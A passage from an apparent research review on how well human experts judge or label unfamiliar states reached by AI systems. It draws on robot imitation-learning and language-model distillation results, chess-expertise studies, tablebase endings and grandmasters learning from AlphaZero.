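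*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports an even larger gain. Average progress on two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket, rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and to 80% after two. The first policy had learned only from people doing the tasks themselves, so some of the gain may come from training on robot data for the first time rather than from the corrections.

These results suggest that the way the Berkeley students gave their labels contributed a lot to their poor performance. The results don't show that people judge strange states well, because the operator in both studies could act, see the effect and adjust. An operator whose first idea was wrong could still record a good recovery.

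The benefit of labelling the learner's states is clearest when the labeller is reliable. In the object-retrieval study described earlier, DAgger beat cloning by 12 points with the same number of labels, which came from a program. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* gave this program the exact position of every object, including those the robot's arm hid from the camera. On its own, the program succeeded in 96.7% of the test scenes. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%.

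The contrast with the Berkeley result fits the idea that label quality decides whether DAgger helps, but doesn't prove it, because the task, the robot and the amount of data also differed. A direct test would have people and a program label the same runs for the same learner.

### Teachers that continue a weaker student's work

A program can also be an unreliable teacher in states that another learner has reached. This is easier to measure with language models, because researchers can stop one model partway through an answer and have another finish it. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a set of mathematics problems. The teacher model solved 85.8% of them by itself, and the smaller student model solved 73.8%. When the teacher finished solutions that the student had started, its accuracy fell as the student's part got longer. When the student finished the teacher's solutions,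 it did better the more the teacher had written.

Some of this loss is inevitable. If the student writes the whole solution, the score is the student's own, so the teacher's accuracy has to approach 73.8% as the student writes more of it. The loss that matters is the one that occurs while the teacher still has room to correct the student's mistakes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, found a much steeper fall on harder competition problems. Their teacher Qwen3-4B solved 61% from scratch but 29% when continuing from half of a student's attempt. They then trained the teachers to finish students' partial solutions, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the accuracy of two teachers before and after this training.

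| Share of the student's attempt already written | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The fall might come from mistakes in the student's text, from its unfamiliar style, or from the difficulty of continuing any long partial solution. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test the teachers on their own partial solutions, so their experiment can't separate these causes.

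*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by sorting the students' attempts by whether they reached a right answer. The teacher's accuracy fell as it inherited more text from failed attempts, but stayed steady or improved as it inherited more from successful ones. Here the teacher was the same model as the student, with a reference solution added to its instructions, so unfamiliarity with the text's author can't explain the fall. Inherited mistakes are the more likely cause. However, a correct beginning also makes the teacher's task easier, which could hide a small loss of accuracy from continuing any long text.

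The effect of the extra training suggests that lack of practice also matters. Qwen3-4B's accuracy after half an attempt rose by 21 points, which could not have happened if the students' mistakes had made the problems impossible to finish. The model also got worse at solving problems from scratch, so recovering from somebody else's mistakes seems to be partly a separate skill. Students taught by the retrained Qwen3-4B averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for those taught by the original.

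Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a "prefix trap" in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. Feedback on the states a student reaches is the most relevant to that student, but the teacher may be unreliable in those states. Their alternative starts the student from points in the teacher's recorded work, mostly early ones. This improved results in mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student. On search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable on the student's states, it worked about as well as ordinary feedback on those states.

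These experiments show that a teacher can do a task well from scratch and still do poorly when continuing flawed work. That makes it more plausible that people have a similar weakness, but it doesn't establish that they do or how large the weakness would be. A person can cross out a bad half-solution and begin again, whereas a language model tends to build on the text it is given. The experiments also scored final answers, not the individual pieces of feedback that a student learns from.

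The comparison is closer for physical tasks, where nobody can undo what has happened. A person who takes over a badly placed robot arm has to start from where it is. If people resemble the retrained teachers, practising recovery from bad positions would prepare them for this better than doing the ordinary task more often.

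## Why expert judgement depends on familiar patterns

Research on human experts suggests why skill at a task may not carry over to situations that another person or a machine has got into. Over years of practice, experts learn many patterns, including what each one means and what usually works. When a situation matches one of these patterns, they notice certain features and a response comes to mind, often before they deliberate. They then check that response with slower thinking.

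Fire commanders studied in the 1980s usually came up with only one option, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out the option, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it. This method is quick, but it relies on the first option being a good one, which it may not be if the fire is unlike any the commander has seen.

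### What chess players see

Much of the evidence comes from chess, because chess ratings measure skill precisely. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

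Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, as single items. When he was shown nine more positions, he recognised the games that four of them came from. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the other five, so recognising the whole position hardly helped. This is encouraging for people who judge AI-visited states, because a position that nobody has seen before can still be made up of familiar parts.

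An experiment with three players can't rule out a small advantage on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 such experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that random boards contain a few familiar groups by chance, which a computer simulation of their theory also predicts. Strong players also know the board itself better. *Are the Advantages of Chess Expertise on Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Capacity* (Smith, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) found that experts were better than novices at noticing changes even among unfamiliar shapes, but only when the shapes were on a chessboard.

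The stored patterns seem to be quite specific. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon estimate that a chess master has stored about 50,000 patterns, or chunks, and report that players recalled mirror-image positions less well than normal ones. A mirror image preserves most of the relations between the pieces, so the players' patterns must include the squares the pieces stand on.

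### What happens outside a speciality

*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) is more useful for understanding judgement than a test of memory alone, because remembering a chess position isn't the same as knowing what to do in it. Chess players specialise in particular *openings*, the sequences of moves that begin a game, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. The study gave expert players positions to remember and problems to solve, some from their own openings and some from outside them. On positions from their own openings, players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill.

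One standard deviation is 200 rating points, and a player with that advantage has about a 76% chance of winning a game. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes the same result as a loss, saying that a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master outside her speciality. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. Players' ratings come largely from games in openings they chose, so the ratings probably already include some of the benefit of familiarity.

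This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity, and most studies of robot teaching lack one like it. The same players judged both kinds of position, so general ability can't explain the gap. Difficulty can't explain it either, provided that the positions outside one player's speciality were on average no harder than those inside it. Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from remembering the recommended plan rather than from judging the position better, since Chassy and Gobet estimate from 76,562 recorded games that masters know about 100,000 opening moves by heart. A person labelling AI-visited states would have neither a remembered plan nor the better judgement that comes with familiarity.

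The players also searched differently. In their own openings they followed a few moves a long way ahead, while in other openings they considered more moves and followed each less far. Searching more broadly makes sense when a player doesn't know which moves deserve attention, but it takes effort, and a labeller with a couple of seconds per item can't do much of it. Chassy and Gobet cite evidence that experts rely mostly on patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time to think. An expert can therefore still reason about an unfamiliar state, but more slowly.

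Another player's opening is only mildly unfamiliar, since any strong player will have seen games that begin with it. Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. A situation created by an AI in another field could be much stranger, and the loss could be larger than one standard deviation. But a grandmaster who plays like a master is still far better than an average player, so even an expert who has lost some accuracy may be the best person available to provide a label.

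### When a familiar answer hides a better one

If a familiar pattern suggests a merely adequate answer, an expert may stop looking for a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set. An expert who finds no matching pattern has a reason to think harder.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured experts' reliance on familiar patterns with a chess position that could be won in two ways. One was smothered mate, a five-move finish taught to all young players, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw a second version, with one piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only the second version. The researchers also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked them to predict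 how many players at each level would find the shorter win in the first version.

| Players, with standard deviations above average | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed | Prediction for the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5) | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | 100% | 59% |
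| Class A players (2) | not tested | 63% | none |
| Class B players (1) | not tested | 13% | none |
| Class C players (average) | not tested | 0% | none |

The International Masters did about as well with the distraction as Class A players did without it, and the Masters about as well as Class B players. In both cases the familiar solution lowered their performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill. The two scores of zero also match, but they can't be used to measure the size of the effect because a score can't fall below zero. In a second experiment with four other problems, the Candidate Masters found the best move 35% of the time, compared with 47% for average players who didn't have the distraction. The very best players mostly avoided the effect, and every grandmaster found the shorter win in the first experiment.

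All the players said they looked for something better after spotting smothered mate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the same three researchers describe an experiment that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters as they searched. The players believed they were considering alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win.

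More time wouldn't necessarily have helped. The players in the first experiment could take as long as they liked, but those who failed spent only eight or nine seconds looking for a shorter win before giving up. They already had an answer that worked and no sign that a better one existed.

The familiar answer in that puzzle still won, so a learner trained on it would have lost little. Another experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts* is more worrying. Twelve players saw three positions from an opening they knew well. A standard plan worked in the first but failed in the second, where one piece stood on a different square. All twelve got both right. The third position kept the misplaced piece but had other small changes that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found this, and none of the other seven players did. Most of them thought of the plan but rejected it because they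 had learned that the misplaced piece ruled it out.

A situation that only an AI would create could easily be like the third position, where nearly everything is familiar but one or two changes reverse the usual answer. Experts with the same training would tend to make the same mistake, so the error would be systematic.

The effect also appears outside chess. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they encountered the problem. One senior expert resolved the contradiction. This fits the chess results, in which more knowledge made players more flexible.

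### When the rules change

Experiments with the card game bridge seem to show the opposite. Bridge players first bid for the number of rounds they expect to win and then play their cards. Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play modified versions against a computer. Changes that affected only how the game looked hurt the novices more, while changes to its deeper structure hurt the experts more. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* gives a new bidding procedure as an example of a deeper change. The usual explanation is that the experts' habits had become so automatic that they were hard to suppress.

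The experts' play worsened more than the novices' in the modified game, but it was still better. A developer choosing labellers from the two groups should still have preferred the experts.

Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. This is a fair reason not to conclude that expertise makes people rigid in their own field. The objection is less reassuring for people who supervise AI systems, who may be in the same position as the bridge players if the system works by conventions that their field doesn't use. In most AI-visited states, though, the rules stay the same and only the situation is unusual, so the chess results are the better guide.

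Experts may fail to adjust to a change even when they are told about it. Wiley describes a study in which accountants had just read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard deductions. The experts were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly.

Some experts adapt well. In 1986 the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki distinguished *routine expertise*, which is speed and accuracy under standard conditions, from *adaptive expertise*, which includes understanding why a procedure works. For example, a cook who knows what an ingredient does, and not only the recipe, can replace it when it is missing. On this view, people become adaptive by working under varied conditions and having reasons to ask why their methods work. Someone who has spent years on nearly identical cases may have had neither the variety nor a reason to ask.

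Psychologists disagree about how far this flexibility can be taught as a general skill. Bilalić and colleagues conclude from the specialisation experiment that problem-solving strategies taught without specific material are unlikely to help future experts much. The grandmasters who escaped the Einstellung effect probably knew the rarer patterns better. If so, people need to see many strange states to be prepared for them, and general advice to keep an open mind will help little.

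### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman had long studied errors in professional judgement, and Klein its successes. Their joint article explains both by setting out two conditions under which intuition deserves trust. First, the environment must provide valid cues, which are things the expert could notice that are reliably related to what will happen or what will work. Second, the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

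Nurses in intensive care can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. People who pick shares get plenty of practice but lack reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The cues don't have to be perfect. Poker players can learn from theirs because good play reliably improves their chances, even though it loses many hands.

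The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if the feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease himself and the resulting illnesses seemed to confirm his skill.

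The states an AI reaches often satisfy the first condition. Objects on a table obey the same physics whether a person or a robot arm moved them, and the rules of chess still apply in a position reached by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. But some cues are valid only because of how people behave. If a pupil uses an advanced theorem correctly, a teacher can usually assume that the simple algebra is right as well. That assumption may not hold for a language model, which can get hard steps right and still make mistakes on easy ones. Such cues can also stop being valid, because retraining a system may change its typical mistakes.

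The second condition is harder to meet because people have had little chance to practise in states that a competent person would avoid, just as a pilot may never have rehearsed the emergency that happens. Even when such states become common, the labeller may learn nothing from them. The Berkeley students never found out whether the movements they marked would have worked, so they could have labelled videos for years without improving.

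People who take over from a running system get incomplete feedback. An operator who always intervenes too early keeps the robot safe every time, but never sees that it would have recovered without help. Each unnecessary takeover looks like a success, so the operator has no reason to wait longer. A reviewer who approves faulty work can be misled into intervening too rarely if the faults appear months later or in another department. Both environments are wicked in Hogarth's sense, although neither person has been careless.

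The conditions apply to individual tasks, so a professional can have expert judgement in some parts of a job and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled with signs of fraud. An expert's reputation, or accuracy on ordinary cases, is therefore weak evidence of how accurate their labels are in the states an AI visits.

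### Whether experts notice that they have left familiar ground

An expert who knew when a state was outside their experience could say so, and the developer could discard the label or ask somebody else. Klein emphasises weather forecasters and engineers, who typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence, and doctors who realise that a case fits no known category. Kahneman emphasises finance professionals and psychotherapists, whose skill at some tasks makes them confident at others where they have no skill.

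They reconcile these cases by separating two abilities. Experts can be good at noticing when a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but people, including experts, are poor at telling which of their own intuitions come from real skill. Sound and unsound intuitions feel much the same, and confidence often depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is.

The chess studies contain examples of both. Chase and Simon's master complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable", so he could tell they were outside his experience. The players who missed the shorter win had no such warning, because the position looked like one they had known since childhood. The twelve experts who made predictions also expected far too many players to find the shorter win. They had already seen both solutions, so hindsight may explain some of their error, and they were predicting other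 people's performance rather than their own.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, asking labellers how sure they are will help with states that look strange. It will help much less with states that look ordinary but differ in one decisive detail, where labellers are most likely to be confident and wrong.

### Judgements of value

The examples so far all had a right answer, even if nobody knew it. There was a correct way for the arm to move, or a best move in the position. But people who supervise AI systems also judge what is good, fair or worth having, and in a sufficiently strange situation those questions may have no settled answer.

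In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, notes that machine-learning systems tend to behave badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Evolution, upbringing and culture formed those values in a limited range of conditions. Even an AI system that tried to help might take people outside that range, for instance by giving them a great deal of power very quickly. Their moral ideas might then no longer apply, or might give more or less random answers. A system that searched for whatever people liked most could also find the cases in which their values fail.

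The rule that each person gets one vote works partly because nobody can make more voters overnight. If a computer could run a thousand copies of somebody's mind, each sincerely claiming to be a person, giving every copy a vote would let the original decide an election, while giving them none would exclude people who may have done nothing wrong. Someone could feel strongly about either answer, but that feeling would come from experience of a world where the question never arose, so its strength is poor evidence that the answer is right.

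One reply is that the right label is whatever the person would conclude after careful reflection, with enough time, better information and help in following the arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A person would then treat their first reaction to the copied voters as a chess player treats a first idea, and check it by thinking more slowly. Reflection clearly helps in some cases. For example, a person may notice that they care about voting because it protects people from being ignored, and work out from there what the copies are owed.

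Dai's argument also casts doubt on the reflection itself. Long reflection with the help of an AI system is an unfamiliar situation too, and Dai warns that such systems could produce arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. The conclusion might also depend on which considerations the person met first, or on who was helping. A chess player who searches further ahead eventually reaches checkmate, but reflection on values has no such decisive outcome to provide feedback, so it can't meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition in the usual way.

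Researchers could test part of this by having people reflect separately, with different helpers and with the arguments in different orders. If their answers kept diverging, that would suggest there was no single right label to collect. Agreement would be harder to interpret. It would nearly settle the question if the right answer is simply what people would accept on reflection, but if moral truth is independent of human opinion, everyone could have made the same mistake.

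A learner can fit whatever answers people give, so training would continue even if some states had no right action. But *d*, which stands for the share of wrong labels in the bound on DAgger's extra cost, would then be undefined.

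## How strong chess players judge positions and moves chosen by machines

Chess is an especially good test of how well experts judge unfamiliar situations, because researchers can check the experts' answers. *Engines*, programs that play the whole game, have been stronger than any human for decades. For positions with up to seven pieces, *tablebases* list the exact result if both sides play perfectly. The Berkeley study of the robot arm had no comparable way to check the movements its students marked.

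An engine's evaluation is good evidence, but it isn't definitive. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) point out that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. A player who disagrees with an engine may therefore not have made a mistake.

### Browne against Belle

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first tablebases, which covered endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, explains the method. Thompson's program listed all 1.9 million legal positions and marked those in which the side with the rook was in checkmate. Working backward, it then marked the positions from which the side with the queen could give checkmate in one move. Next it marked the positions in which every move by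 the defender led to one of those, and it repeated these two steps until it had found every win, the longest of which takes 31 moves.

Top players told Thompson and Friedel that winning with a queen against a rook was easy, but they repeatedly failed to beat Thompson's chess machine, Belle, which used the tablebase to defend perfectly. The best-known of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won the US championship several times. He started from one of the two positions that take the maximum of 31 moves to win. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had fifty moves to take the rook or give checkmate. After 45 moves he saw that he would not make it and conceded a draw. He studied the ending, played again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

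Accounts differ on the date. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, gives 1978, as do the published records of both games. *(Game-)tree searcher search*, an article in a computer-games journal, dates Belle's successful defence to 1977, and Friedel remembers it as part of a tournament in New Jersey in the early 1980s. The game records are probably the most reliable. Nobody disputes that Browne failed the first time.

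Chess writers had known since the eighteenth century that a queen beats a rook, but they thought the win was easier than it is. A defender usually keeps the rook near the king, because a rook on its own tends to be lost to a *fork*, a check that also attacks the rook. The defence that lasts longest often puts the rook on a distant square that happens to be safe, and Belle could find such moves by looking them up. In one common set-up, the attacker has to make a counterintuitive move, such as pulling the queen back from a square where it seems to dominate the board. John Nunn, a grandmaster who wrote a book on these endings, thinks players need to know the method in advance.

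Browne was probably facing positions that few human opponents would have given him. The rematch suggests that their unfamiliarity was part of his problem, since his general skill can't have changed much within a month, though the new starting position may also have suited him better. The ending was clearly difficult too, because he needed all fifty moves even after studying it.

Friedel tells a similar story about Peter Leko, who later became one of the world's best players. At 14, Leko failed against the computer, worked out a method in bed that night and won without a mistake the next morning. Browne and Leko had both tried their ideas against a defence that exploited every error, so they knew what they had to fix.

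According to the chess-software company ChessBase, most grandmasters still can't win this ending against perfect defence, and some have practised the defence in case they ever need it. In 2001 Peter Svidler reached the ending against Boris Gelfand, who made him play it out, and Svidler missed a winning fork. His human opponent had given him the kind of problems that the computer Belle had given Browne. The situations that people find unfamiliar can therefore change as they learn from machines and use what they learn against each other.

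Perfect play looks stranger in longer endings. *Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé on a perfect 262-move win that Thompson found with rook and knight against two knights. Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Nobody tested this impression. Even if he is right about the overall plan, a grandmaster would probably still make fewer outright mistakes than a beginner.

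### How much difficulty explains

Anderson and colleagues studied human error on a much larger scale. They collected 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million online games between amateurs, and 880,000 from about a million tournament games between very strong players, all in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if the tablebase showed that it made the result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. This standard is lenient, because a player who wastes time but keeps a winning position hasn't blundered, so Browne could have missed his deadline without making a single blunder.

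They measured a position's difficulty by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 14 of them spoil the result, the blunder potential is 0.7. Somebody moving at random would blunder 70% of the time. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits how often they go wrong:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here β is the blunder potential, and c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given safe move than any given blunder. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the strong players, which gives these rates:

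| Blunder potential (β) | Amateurs | Strong players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The strong players blunder more often at 0.9 than the amateurs do at 0.3. In the raw data, too, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, made more errors in the most dangerous positions than players rated 1200 made in fairly safe ones.

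Anderson and colleagues then tested how well each factor predicts whether an amateur will blunder. In their sample, half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the position's difficulty was right 75% of the time. One given only the two players' ratings was right 55% of the time, and one given only the player's remaining time was right 53% of the time. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve on 75%.

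Skill still matters, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. This is why a player rated 1800 nearly always beats one rated 1200. Skill also predicted blunders better when the researchers held the position fixed. In 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, compared with 54% for time.

The time result comes from games in which each player had three minutes in total, so it can't show what an extra hour of thought would do. The blunder rate barely changed until about ten seconds remained. At that point it ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on skill, but as the clock approached zero, most of the benefit of expertise disappeared and players of every level blundered about 11% of the time.

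These results show that comparing error rates in ordinary and AI-visited states is risky unless the states are matched for difficulty. Suppose an amateur usually faces positions with a blunder potential of 0.5, and a machine leads them into positions where it is 0.7. By the formula, their blunder rate more than doubles, from 6.3% to 13.5%, even if they know both kinds of position equally well. Similarly, a person correcting a robot could make more errors if the robot keeps getting into tight corners where only one movement works.

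### Looking for the effect of unfamiliarity

Anderson and colleagues did not measure the effect of familiarity, and their prediction test used only the 320,000 most common positions. But researchers could use the same records to compare rare and common positions with equal blunder potential. The best available estimate of the effect comes from the study of opening specialists described earlier, in which players performed about 200 rating points worse in unfamiliar openings. In the tablebase study, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 hurt play more than lowering an amateur's rating by 600 points. So mild unfamiliarity seems to matter less than a modest increase in difficulty. The comparison is rough because one study used full boards and the other used simple endings.

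Chess960 is a more direct test because it shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements, which makes remembered openings of little use. The best players at ordinary chess also tend to do well at it. Wesley So won the first official world championship in 2019 and Hikaru Nakamura won the next in 2022, and both were already among the world's leading grandmasters. This suggests that much of their skill carries over, but they could also have won if every player had become less accurate by the same amount.

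To measure the loss, researchers would need to score the same players' moves in both versions, with equal time and in positions of similar difficulty. They would also need to focus on the early moves, because the game grows more like ordinary chess as the pieces reach more normal squares.

Results from the tablebase study suggest that experience affects errors in ways difficulty can't explain. Some positions occurred often enough for Anderson and colleagues to compare blunder rates after different moves by the opponent. The right answer was the same however the position had arisen. Yet in more than a tenth of these positions, the blunder rate differed by at least five percentage points between the opponent's two most common preceding moves. In over 1%, it differed by 20 points or more.

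Anderson and colleagues suggest that the previous moves may draw a player's attention to the wrong part of the board. Those moves may also show whether the player had understood the position, since players with a good plan tend to reach a position through different moves from players with a bad one. Under either explanation, somebody who takes over from a machine may find even a familiar position harder to judge than usual, because they didn't make the plan that led to it.

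The study also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in these positions and could do no worse than draw, so a clever gamble can't explain the errors. The pattern remained even among players who had enough time and had spent longer than usual on the move. The researchers compare this pattern to the way children first say "spoke", then switch to "speaked" when they discover the rule for past tenses, and later learn the exceptions. Moderately skilled chess players may similarly be applying a good rule where it doesn't hold. People who label AI-visited states could make the same mistake, in which case a developer who chose the more highly rated labeller would get worse labels on those states.

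Players did seem to notice when a position was hard for them. They blundered on about 4% of the moves they played almost instantly and on more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. Thinking for longer is unlikely to have made them worse, so they were probably spending more time on positions they found hard. A developer could use hesitation as a simple sign that a label needs checking. This would miss players who quickly found a familiar but inferior answer, as in the smothered-mate experiment.

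Judging where someone else went wrong is a different skill, and closer to what a supervisor does. Anderson and colleagues asked 720 visitors from two chess forums to look at pairs of positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and say in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, and a program that relied mainly on blunder potential was right 79% of the time. The program had an advantage because it used the tablebase to identify which moves were blunders. Still, a simple measure of danger seems to predict where mistakes happen better than people who know the game do.

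### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Tablebases cover only simple endings, so they can't be used to test how experts judge a machine's ideas in the middle of a game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't, and to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik (a former world champion), Dommaraju Gukesh (who later became world champion), Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

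AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in its network that was stronger in the preferred one. Each pattern was a candidate *concept*. They searched only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves.

The researchers then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final version, on examples of each candidate concept. They kept a concept only if the earlier version could learn it and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

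Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's choice and its main calculations. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of positions:

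| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After, on new positions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 more |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 more |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 more |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 more |

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles across all three stages. Together, the players matched AlphaZero 13 times out of 52 before the lesson and 24 times out of 52 after it. If every answer were independent, the difference would be a little over two standard errors, so it was probably not due to luck, though it could have been. The fourth player matched AlphaZero on only one more position after the lesson.

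The study had no control group, so the grandmasters' improvement has two other possible explanations. The later positions may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned what sort of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster could do better by distrusting the natural move, without understanding any particular concept. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared examples of a concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the random positions helped less. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions as a control.

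The grandmasters may have misjudged fewer than three-quarters of the positions, despite their low scores at the start. AlphaZero is far stronger than they are, and the concepts came from positions where two versions of it chose different moves. Some of the moves the grandmasters preferred may have been nearly as good as AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues note that people with an advantage often simplify the position to win quickly and safely, while AlphaZero's training didn't favor quick wins. A grandmaster could therefore score zero for choosing a safe way to win. AlphaZero can also be wrong, and the researchers cite evidence that small changes to a position may mislead it.

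A fairer score would measure how much each choice reduced the player's chances, according to several strong engines. A labeller who picks the second-best of 30 moves gives the learner much better advice than one who picks a move that loses a queen, but the study counts both as wrong.

In one position, a grandmaster made the natural move of bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This small difference mattered four moves later, when White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice left White better with the pawn on its new square, but losing with the pawn on its original square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". This player had matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the four positions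 for that concept, and matched two of four afterwards.

In another case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position that tested the same concept. In the new position, AlphaZero was a pawn down and pushed a pawn on the side of the board to gain space instead of trying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster considered the push but rejected it because Black could keep the extra pawn with a rook move. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there. The grandmaster had seen the right move and the most important reply but misjudged the resulting position.

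Schut and colleagues say that in the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something else. They suggest that the players trusted their existing strategies more than what they had just learned. These players found the better move and rejected it, whereas players in the Einstellung experiments hardly looked at the squares they needed for the better move.

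A developer collecting labels from such experts would benefit from asking for a short list of moves, with the expert's confidence in each, instead of a single answer. The list would often contain the machine's move. The developer could then choose among the moves using a method stronger than the expert's judgment, such as a deep search or playing each move out.

The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's lines is weak evidence that they could have recognised a good idea without help, because they knew that the moves came from AlphaZero and that the researchers regarded them as solutions. The study could have tested whether they could by mixing in plausible but inferior lines that were also presented as AlphaZero's solutions. A player who called those "clever" too would show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

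### Move 37 and the problem of strange moves

The most famous case of experts facing a machine's unexpected move comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that preceded AlphaZero, played Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation. On the 37th move of their second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge of the board than professionals would normally consider at that stage. Schut and colleagues say the move completely surprised the commentators and Lee.

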